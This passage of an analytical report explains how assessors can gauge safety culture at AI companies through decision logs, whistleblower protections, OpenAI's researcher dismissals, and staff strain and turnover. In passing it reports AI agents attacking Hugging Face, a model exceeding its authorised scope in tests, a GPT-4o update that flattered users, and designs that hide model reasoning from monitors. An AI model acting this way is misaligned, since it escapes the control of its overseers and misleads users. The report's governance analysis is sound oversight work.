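| Risk officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31% | Ratio of that person's cash pay to the head of product's |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 31% | An independent director on the safety committee has technical experience of AI safety or security |
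| Risk committee meets more often than the average bank's | 44% | Committee meets before every major release, and its yearly number of meetings is on record |

The researchers combined the six components using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of their shared variation as possible. They therefore did not have to choose the weights themselves.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7%. An index one standard deviation higher went with tail risk 5.4% lower the following year when they compared banks with one another, and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. These are percentages of the 4.7%, so the average loss on those days would be about 4.4% or 4.1%, a modest effect.

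The differences were larger in the crisis. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008, and an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. The researchers warn against applying the crisis figures to ordinary years. Banks with strong risk management also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that difference disappeared once the analysis properly accounted for bank size.

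None of this proves that strong risk managers made banks safer, because a cautious bank may both avoid risk and promote its risk officer. There is some evidence that banks' cultures differ in lasting ways. The banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed culture, but not of changes in caution, as when a scare leads a bank to cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year.

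To deal with that, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. Banks with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk. This is decent evidence, though banks of similar size may also have changed in other ways at the same time. The researchers claim only that shifting attitudes to risk can't explain the whole association, and say the two explanations are hard to separate.

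The index is also more useful than its separate components. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated mainly with the risk officer's relative pay. When the researchers compared each bank with itself at different times, neither pay nor oversight had a significant association with tail risk on its own. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so having one couldn't distinguish the banks that coped from those that didn't. Whether an AI company has a head of safety will probably be uninformative for the same reason.

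The pay items need the most care. A founder who takes a token salary makes any ratio to the chief executive's pay meaningless, so the table uses the head of product's pay instead. The ratio excludes shares, just as the bank study excluded share awards to risk officers, but the assessor should record them separately because a head of safety with a large holding gains from a successful launch. There are too few frontier developers to produce stable statistical weights, so the assessor should report each of the six items separately. Nobody has yet tested whether the items predict anything at an AI company.

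### Keeping a log of decisions

Each log entry should include the date, the safety team's recommendation, how many days of delay it would have caused, who decided, the reasons given, and what the company then did. Managers often agree to only part of a request, so "accepted" should mean that the company carried out the recommendation in full. If the team asks for four more weeks of testing and gets one, the log should include both numbers.

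In a hypothetical log of 40 recommendations from one year, management accepted 30, or 75%. It accepted three of the eight that would have delayed a release, or 37.5%, and 27 of the other 32, or 84%. The company could truthfully advertise the 75%, but the 37.5% is a better guide to what happens when a recommendation would delay a release. With only eight such cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 9% to 76%, so an assessor should also read the eight files.

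Staff who expect management to refuse a recommendation may stop making it. Suppose that in the following year the invented team recommends only two delays, and management accepts both, along with 27 of 32 other recommendations. Acceptance of delays rises from 37.5% to 100%, and overall acceptance from 75% to 85%, but the team gets two delays instead of three. To detect whether staff are holding back, the assessor can have each tester privately write down, before the launch meeting, what he would recommend if the decision were his. She can then compare these notes, and earlier drafts of the recommendation, with what the team sent to management.

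Advice can also be too mild for anyone to reject. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". A log would have recorded this as accepted advice. Evaluators can check for this problem by giving a sample of test results to outside experts who don't know what the team recommended, and asking what they would have advised. If the experts regularly recommend more than the team did, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of the team's influence.

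The log can also understate a safety team's influence. Kolter's committee caused many of its delays by asking for information, but a count of formal requests would have shown only two. A company should not aim for 100% either, since safety teams make mistakes and some overrides are right. If the company writes down its reason for each override, the assessor can judge which ones were right.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

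In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. By the company's account, automated tests and trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

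This case is hard to log. The testers had a feeling about the model, but if none of them turned it into a recommendation, a log of formal advice would show no override. A separate column for doubts that fell short of a recommendation would have recorded theirs. The case also shows how managers can miss a warning without ignoring anybody. They weighed a few people's impressions against favourable numbers that didn't measure flattery.

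In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a launch because of a safety test counts in OpenAI's favour.

How much influence the decision to shelve the model shows depends on who asked for it. OpenAI was already under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that in August the company promised to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*, and that Glaese said staff whose training work fell short of the new requirements would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" for as long as it took. Executives therefore had strong reasons of their own to hold the model back. An assessor would look for the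 first written proposal to shelve it, and for anyone in the leadership who objected. The decision is good evidence of influence if safety staff proposed it and overcame resistance. If everybody agreed from the start, it shows that the test results counted, but not what would happen in a disagreement.

### Veto or advice

The argument for giving a safety team a veto rests on incentives. The company benefits from a launch at once, while the harm may come later, fall on other people or never happen, so executives will tend to discount it. Advisers can measure the danger accurately and still be overruled, as NASA's and Boeing's safety engineers were when schedules were slipping. A veto also makes it clear who is responsible if the team could have stopped a release and didn't.

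There is a reasonable case for leaving the team as advisers rather than giving it a veto. Safety staff are experts in what could go wrong, not in what users lose by waiting, and a mistaken test could hold back a model that is safer than the one already in service. People with a veto may hesitate to use it over anything less than a disaster, while advisers can be blunt because their advice doesn't stop the launch. Management also has more reason to appoint a compliant head of safety if that person can block its products. And an executive who makes the final decision can't shift responsibility for it to the safety team.

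The bank study can't settle this, because none of its six components is a right to block a trade. It supports having a senior, well-paid risk officer together with an experienced and active board committee. The choice may also soon change form. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If work stops until someone accepts the documentation, that person holds a veto regardless of their formal title.

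A sensible compromise is to let the safety team's objection hold a launch for a fixed period, say ten working days, while a board committee outside the executives' control answers it in writing. The team could then force a decision without having the final say, and executives could no longer dismiss its advice among themselves. The committee would need enough staff to examine the objection itself, or it would have to rely on the executives' account. OpenAI already has a Safety Advisory Group and Kolter's board committee, so an assessor there should ask whether the group can take a rejected recommendation straight to the committee, and whether it has ever done so.

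## Checking whether staff can raise concerns without harm

A decision log shows how management treats a safety team's official advice. A tester who disagrees with that advice has to object on her own, and she risks her job in a way the team does not. An assessor can check whether she can object safely by tracking concerns from stage to stage, comparing the protections the company and the law promise her, and finding out what happened to people who spoke up before her.

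### From a manager to the public

Suppose the tester finds that her team marked a test for dangerous cyber abilities as complete although a third of it never ran. She can report this to five kinds of recipient, usually in the order below.

| Recipient | What can stop the concern | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | He disagrees, forgets, or doesn't want to delay the launch | Often none, at best a chat message |
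| Internal channel, such as a hotline or the legal department | Investigators can't judge the technical point, or she fears they will identify her | Case number, dates and outcome |
| Board | Executives decide which cases directors see | Board papers and minutes |
| Regulator | No law covers the problem, or nobody has time to follow it up | A complaint that the company may never see |
| Public | Confidentiality terms, or fear for her shares and her next job | A permanent one, often with her name |

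Concerns are most easily lost at the first stage, because a conversation with a manager leaves little written record. An assessor can ask a sample of staff which problems they raised informally in the past year, then check whether each one appears in the company's files.

A concern can also reach executives and have no effect. In a letter to OpenAI, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. The warnings came months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. If the account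 is right, the employees could reach executives and got an answer, but their warnings had no influence. An assessor should therefore record what the company did about each concern as well as whether anyone heard it.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through the press. Six were about OpenAI and five about xAI. The group concluded that in each case internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem, but it worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. The cases show that some internal channels fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because concerns that companies resolve internally rarely reach the press.

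### What company policies promise

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers sixteen questions about whistleblowing. Z.ai preferred not to answer them. The table compares the main answers from the other four companies that responded.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | No | Yes, Google's code of conduct | No |
| Covers safety concerns that involve no breach of law or policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
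| Whom it protects | Current employees, contractors | Also former employees, research partners, suppliers and people who help a reporter | Same as Anthropic | No answer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical measures specified |
| Deadlines for replies | None | No answer | Receipt in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | None |
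| Defined penalties for managers who retaliate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All four companies said their investigators could open a case against senior management and hire outside experts without approval. This answer most needs checking, because at xAI the legal or compliance department oversees the investigators, and that department would normally defend the company if the person who raised the concern sued. An assessor should ask whether investigators have ever opened a case against an executive, and who read the result.

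None of the four said its policy included concrete remedies for someone who suffers retaliation, such as compensation or getting the job back. Penalties for managers who retaliate may deter others, but they do little for an employee who has already lost her job.

Another survey question was whether policies protected staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the most generous option, "broadly protected", but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws. A researcher who relied on the survey answer could believe the company would protect her for talking to a non-profit, which the note does not support. An assessor should read the policy text before accepting a survey answer, and should ask two or three employees what they think they are allowed to do in a realistic case.

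Anonymity also has practical limits. If only four people ran the incomplete test, anyone who reads a report about it can narrow the author down to those four, even if the hotline is encrypted. Companies can also search for sources. AIWI describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to work out who had seen information that later appeared in the press. A company has a legitimate interest in finding people who leak its secrets, but staff who know about the tool may trust the hotline less. The company can help by having an outside firm run the hotline and barring the security team from the hotline's records.

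None of the sixteen questions covers how many concerns staff raised or what happened to them. A company could therefore score well in this part of the survey even if nobody uses its reporting channel.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). AIWI puts this at 85% of his family's net worth. When the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested equity, dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it unless the promise was mutual.

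According to a forum post that AIWI cites, the terms had bound more than 500 former employees, and only five had publicly confirmed their release. Most people would have no reason to announce their release, so the others may well be free too. Someone inside the company could find out by comparing the list of signed agreements with the release letters.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and six who did not give their names, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid staff from criticizing them over risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who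 disclose confidential information about risks to the public after other routes have failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, since the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when they speak out.

They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but releasing a dangerous AI model may be legal, so staff who report it may not be protected.

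### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of the gap. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the same kind of duties who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act uses "catastrophic risk" only for very large harms, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

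Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action taken. Each quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, but not with anyone the report accuses. If the employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

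The act's main weakness is its narrow coverage. It protects the tester, but it may not protect an engineer on the training team who notices the same problem, and it would not protect a contractor. Anyone it doesn't cover would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law. SB 53's monthly updates also make OpenAI's 2025 answer on deadlines out of date, so an assessor should ask to see the updates.

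The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, trainees, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They can go straight to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous channel for these reports since November 2025. A company that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. However, the report must concern a breach. Skipping a risk assessment that the act requires could well be a breach, but making a reckless decision after completing one may not be. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so it may not protect an employee in San Francisco.

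The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Congress on 15 May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

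The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would also cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company had broken no other law. This is close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if the department did not act. The congress.wiki page on the bill lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. Employees could not sign these rights away.

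### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A month before the dismissals, a news site had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

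OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public, and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

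The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, a non-profit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

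Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem, so the reason for Wang's dismissal remains unclear.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers had criticised the company openly for weeks, which counts in its favour. In September Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. But OpenAI dismissed him less than three weeks later, and all three researchers say they had spent their last months there arguing for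 more cooperation on safety across the industry.

An assessor with access to the files should compare the three with other employees. If product engineers also used Signal with people outside the company and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation becomes much weaker. The assessor would also want the policy as it stood before the investigation, the written findings on each person, and the names of the managers who made the decision. Those managers should not include anyone whose work the researchers had criticised.

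Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the dismissals can discourage other staff from speaking up. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. An auditor who relies on candid answers from staff would then learn less. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed any other employees after they raised safety concerns.

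OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 raises a similar problem of proof. She was a senior executive working on safety who had objected to a planned "adult mode" and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. An assessor could at least compare the dates of the discrimination complaint and her objections, and check who chose the investigator. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because the harms she warned of fall well outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

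### Speaking out in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, then wrote publicly that Coxon was "correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties responded by calling for new rules.

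Hubinger's post is better evidence than the resignation about whether staff can speak up at Anthropic. People who are leaving have less to lose, as was also true of David Robinson and Mrinank Sharma, who made public statements when they left OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Hubinger publicly agreed with a critic while still employed, so he was relying on Anthropic's tolerance. But this is only one case, and Hubinger is well known, which gives him some protection that a junior tester lacks. His post also concerned a danger that Anthropic's own leaders discuss. A harder test would be a junior employee publicly disputing a specific safety claim about a model the company is selling.

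Staff can reduce the individual risk by acting together, because a company finds it harder to single out one person among many. In the summer of 2026, Wang and employees of several major developers signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. But a group letter has to be general enough for everyone to sign, so it is a poor way to report a specific problem, such as a third of one test never being run.

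### Where protection ends

Whether the law protects a disclosure depends mainly on what the employee discloses and to whom. A disclosure isn't protected just because it concerns safety. Under SB 53, the tester may tell the attorney general about the incomplete test if she has reasonable cause to believe it poses a catastrophic risk. The act doesn't give her the right to tell a non-profit or a journalist. Korbak's internal complaint that METR would get too little access might qualify for protection, but for his messages to Greenblatt, he would probably have to rely on whatever permission OpenAI had given him.

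The EU directive goes further by protecting some public disclosures. The employee must normally have reported to an authority first and received no appropriate response in time. She can go public first if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence.

US federal law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester can therefore show a lawyer the test results before deciding what to do, which is much safer than asking a friend at another laboratory.

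Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential, even from well-meaning outsiders. A description of a new model design could help a competitor build a more capable system with fewer safeguards, and stolen model files could do far more harm than a missed test. But a staff member's concern may be about the confidential information itself. The three researchers at OpenAI worried about designs that would hide a model's reasoning, a danger that is hard to discuss fully with an outside expert without describing the design.

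Anthropic told employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. This prevents METR from examining some important questions, but employees know the rule before they speak. A fuller rule would name someone outside the product teams who can approve an exception within, say, three working days, and would require the company to keep a list of refusals. An assessor could then see how often the company had used confidentiality to keep a safety question from its auditors.

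### A procedure for technical disagreement

Most hotlines suit misconduct such as fraud or harassment, where an investigator can establish what happened. But many AI safety concerns are disagreements between competent people about what a test result means. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, has a separate procedure for professional disagreements, the Differing Professional Opinions programme.

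Under the commission's Management Directive 10.159, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision first tries to settle the matter with her manager. If that fails, she submits a written statement of the decision, her objection and the possible consequences. A small panel of people who took no part in the decision examines the case, and she can propose candidates for one seat. The panel reports to a senior manager, who issues a written decision that she can appeal to the top of the agency. The commission can publish the file if she agrees.

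Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that safety equipment could withstand shaking from newly studied earthquake faults. The panel disagreed, and the commission rejected his appeal in 2014. But the commission had to answer his technical argument, and anyone can read both sides.

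An AI developer could adopt the procedure almost unchanged, though it would need to be faster. The tester would write a two-page objection, three people would answer it within ten working days, and the company would delay the launch until they did. At least one of the three should come from outside the company, because the company profits from a release, while the commission earns nothing extra by keeping a reactor open. The procedure can't replace an anonymous hotline, since the tester has to argue her case under her own name.

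### Counting reports and following up reporters

Once a channel exists, an assessor can measure how staff use it. Suppose a developer's 260 safety and security staff made 13 reports last year (5 per 100 staff) and 4 this year (1.5 per 100). Management might present the fall as a sign of fewer problems.

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) gives a reason to doubt this. They examined more than a million internal reports from roughly a thousand publicly traded US companies, using data from NAVEX, a large hotline provider. An increase of one standard deviation in staff use of the systems was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement payments over the next three years.

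The likely explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits, so the study doesn't prove that the reports themselves reduced lawsuits. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment or theft, and nobody has tested whether the result holds for AI safety. The study is still enough to reject the assumption that fewer reports are better.

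The share of anonymous reports helps interpret a change in the number of reports. If 5 of the 13 reports were anonymous last year and 3 of the 4 this year, the share has risen from 38% to 75% while the total has fallen. Fear would produce this pattern, especially if the company had dismissed a critic in between. With only four reports, though, one person's choice moves the share by 25 points. A new anonymous hotline could also raise the share, but it would be more likely to increase the total than reduce it. A confidential survey of psychological safety can help distinguish these explanations.

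Reply time should run from the report to the first answer that addresses its substance, not to an automatic receipt. Unanswered reports should be counted separately. If the company answered nine of the 13 reports in a median of six days and never answered the other four, reporting only the median would be misleading.

The share of reports that investigators substantiate is easy to misread, because a low share may mean either that staff report trivial things or that investigators demand too much proof. For technical disagreements, the assessor should instead count how often the company changed something, how often it gave written reasons for not doing so, and how often it did neither.

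The most important measure is what happened to the people who reported concerns. A year after each report, the assessor compares their pay, promotions, projects, access to compute and continued employment with those of similar colleagues who did not report. Suppose 3 of 12 named reporters (25%) have left, against 10% of their colleagues. Chance alone would produce three or more departures about one time in nine, so the assessor should combine several years of data and read the individual files. This comparison leaves out anonymous reporters, but if they can return to the hotline with a case number, its staff can ask them a year later whether anything happened to them.

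## Tracking workload, strain and departures

Most safety staff never file a report, so an assessor who follows up only with those who do will miss most of the team. Tired testers can do worse work without anyone objecting, and experienced people can leave while new hires keep headcount nearly the same.

An assessor should check working hours first, because long hours can hide a shortage of staff. The invented team of 12 testers had three weeks for 400 person-days of testing. At eight hours to a person-day, they could finish on time if each worked 89 hours a week, and an assessor who asked only whether the tests were complete would conclude that the team was big enough. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have described development pushes that last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a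 week, though those accounts are not specific to safety teams. Such a push would barely change a person's average hours, since three 90-hour weeks add only about three hours to a 40-hour weekly average over the year. The assessor should therefore also record each person's longest run of days without a break and their unused leave.

### What staff have described

The older research concerns responsible-AI staff, who work mainly on problems such as unfair or opaque products. Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues published interviews with 26 of them in 2021. Many said that their companies acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators, and that colleagues did this work on top of their ordinary jobs with little credit. In a 2023 study, Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed 25 people and found that product launches took priority over ethics work, managers rewarded what they could measure,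 and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. Staff who raised problems took considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

Samples this small show what can go wrong but not how often. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the teams that test frontier models. An assessor can still easily check the finding about reorganisations at a company like OpenAI by counting how many managers each safety employee has had in two years.

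The fullest public accounts of frontier safety teams come from people who resigned. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left in May 2024 after a long disagreement with its leaders over the company's priorities. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*) and that his team had been "struggling for compute" (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). Company records could confirm or refute the complaint about compute, and the later reporting on the unmet 20% pledge supports it.

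Mrinank Sharma's complaint is much harder to check. Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no decision and didn't say where the pressure came from. He also said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in wider society, and he praised his colleagues warmly. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) attributed the pressure to the safety team, but the letter describes it across the whole organisation, which is a reason to read such letters in the original. Sharma had set out his concerns in more detail in two internal documents, one of them about transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing either. An assessor inside Anthropic should ask to see them.

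The fullest account of workload is David Robinson's October 2026 essay, which describes a culture of "perpetual sprints" at OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable. Robinson also wrote that AI developers operate with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear plants or busy airports, Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports. Redundancy here means spare people and repeated checks, so that one person's mistake doesn't cause an accident. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that Robinson could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy building and testing systems that it had very little time for them. If he is right, overwork also weakens staff voice, because people who are always preparing the next launch have little time to argue about how the company runs them.

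His 12 launches in three and a half years may understate the pace. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that his LinkedIn profile places him in OpenAI's Safety Systems team only from October 2024. If all 12 launches came after that, the team had one every two months.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, its spokesman also said the company was securing its testing environments better, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim about holding models back. But OpenAI didn't say in its reply whether safety staff have enough time, and more monitoring and more outside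 evaluators could well add to their work.

### Measuring strain

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publishes a free questionnaire called the Management Standards Indicator Tool. It has 35 statements in seven areas. The last column of the table below suggests what a poor score might reflect in a safety team.

| Area | Statements | Possible cause of a poor score |
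|---|---|---|
| Demands | 8 | Launch dates leave too little time for the tests |
| Control | 6 | Product managers decide which tests to run and how |
| Managers' support | 5 | Nobody helps when a test fails the night before a decision |
| Colleagues' support | 4 | Only one person understands each kind of test |
| Relationships | 4 | Engineers are hostile to testers who delay them |
| Role | 5 | Testers don't know who signs off a result |
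| Change | 3 | Management reorganises the team without consulting it |

Staff rate each statement from 1 to 5 by how often it is true or how much they agree. The assessor reverses the scores for negative statements, such as "I have unachievable deadlines", so that 5 is always the best answer. The assessor then averages the scores in each area. A tester who answers "often" to five of the eight statements about demands and "sometimes" to the other three scores 2.4.

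The regulator's benchmarks come from British workplaces that may have little in common with an AI developer. A company learns more by comparing its safety team with its other technical staff and with the team's own score a year earlier. The regulator also advises employers to discuss the results with staff before choosing a remedy, because a score of 2.4 doesn't show whether the team needs more people or fewer launches.

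This questionnaire measures working conditions, so an assessor who also wants to measure their effect on staff can add a burnout inventory. The best known is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, whose general version has 16 statements that staff rate from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). They cover exhaustion, cynicism about the work, and the sense of doing it well. The three scores should stay separate, because a tester can be exhausted and still believe in the job. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory is free and has a seven-question scale for work-related exhaustion, scored from 0 to 100, but it doesn't measure cynicism.

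Cynicism deserves particular attention in a safety team. Testers may doubt that their work makes a difference because they are exhausted, or because management keeps ignoring it. If the decision log records that management rejected most recommendations to delay a release, their doubts may be justified, and time off won't resolve them.

Neither inventory covers what Sharma described. Hospital researchers call something close to it moral distress, the strain of being unable to do what one believes is right. In one of their questionnaires, the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, staff rate 27 situations from 0 to 4, first for how often they occur and then for how distressing they are. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score for each situation. An assessor could write a few situations for AI staff, such as "I signed off a test that I thought was incomplete". A tester who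 rates this 3 for frequency and 4 for distress scores 12 out of 16. These items would be untested, so the assessor should use them to start conversations, not to rank companies.

Employers also need to act on the results. ISO 45003, an international guideline from 2021, advises them to treat excessive workload, unclear roles, poor support and job insecurity as workplace hazards. They should consult staff, assess the risks, remove the causes where they can, and only then rely on training or counselling. For a safety team, that means moving a launch date or hiring testers before offering stress management support. The guideline isn't binding, but an assessor can ask for the company's latest assessment of these risks and one change management made because of it.

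### Counting departures

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, estimated that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 employees who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). A loss of 14 people is 47% of the starting group. Personnel departments usually divide departures by average headcount instead. If OpenAI hired nobody for this work, the average was 23 and the rate was 61%.

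Kokotajlo's wording does not make it entirely clear whether the 16 people remaining included new hires. If five of them were new, 19 of the original 30 had left, which is 63% of the starting group and 83% of average headcount. His figures are also rounded. A fall from 28 to 18 would be a loss of 36%, and a fall from 32 to 14 a loss of 56%. OpenAI gave Fortune a general statement about its safety record but no headcount. The estimate shows a heavy loss but is too imprecise to compare OpenAI with another company.

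An assessor with payroll data can report both percentages. The share of the starting group that has left shows how much experience the team has lost, while departures divided by average headcount can be compared between teams of different sizes. Both need a stated period, since 61% in eight months is much worse than 61% in two years.

Resignations, dismissals, transfers and team dissolutions have different causes and should be recorded separately. The dismissals of October 2026, for example, are not evidence of how many people wanted to leave. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024, it folded the team's work into its other research, and Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining safety staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. A count of departures from the company would include only those who resigned, even though everyone had left the team.

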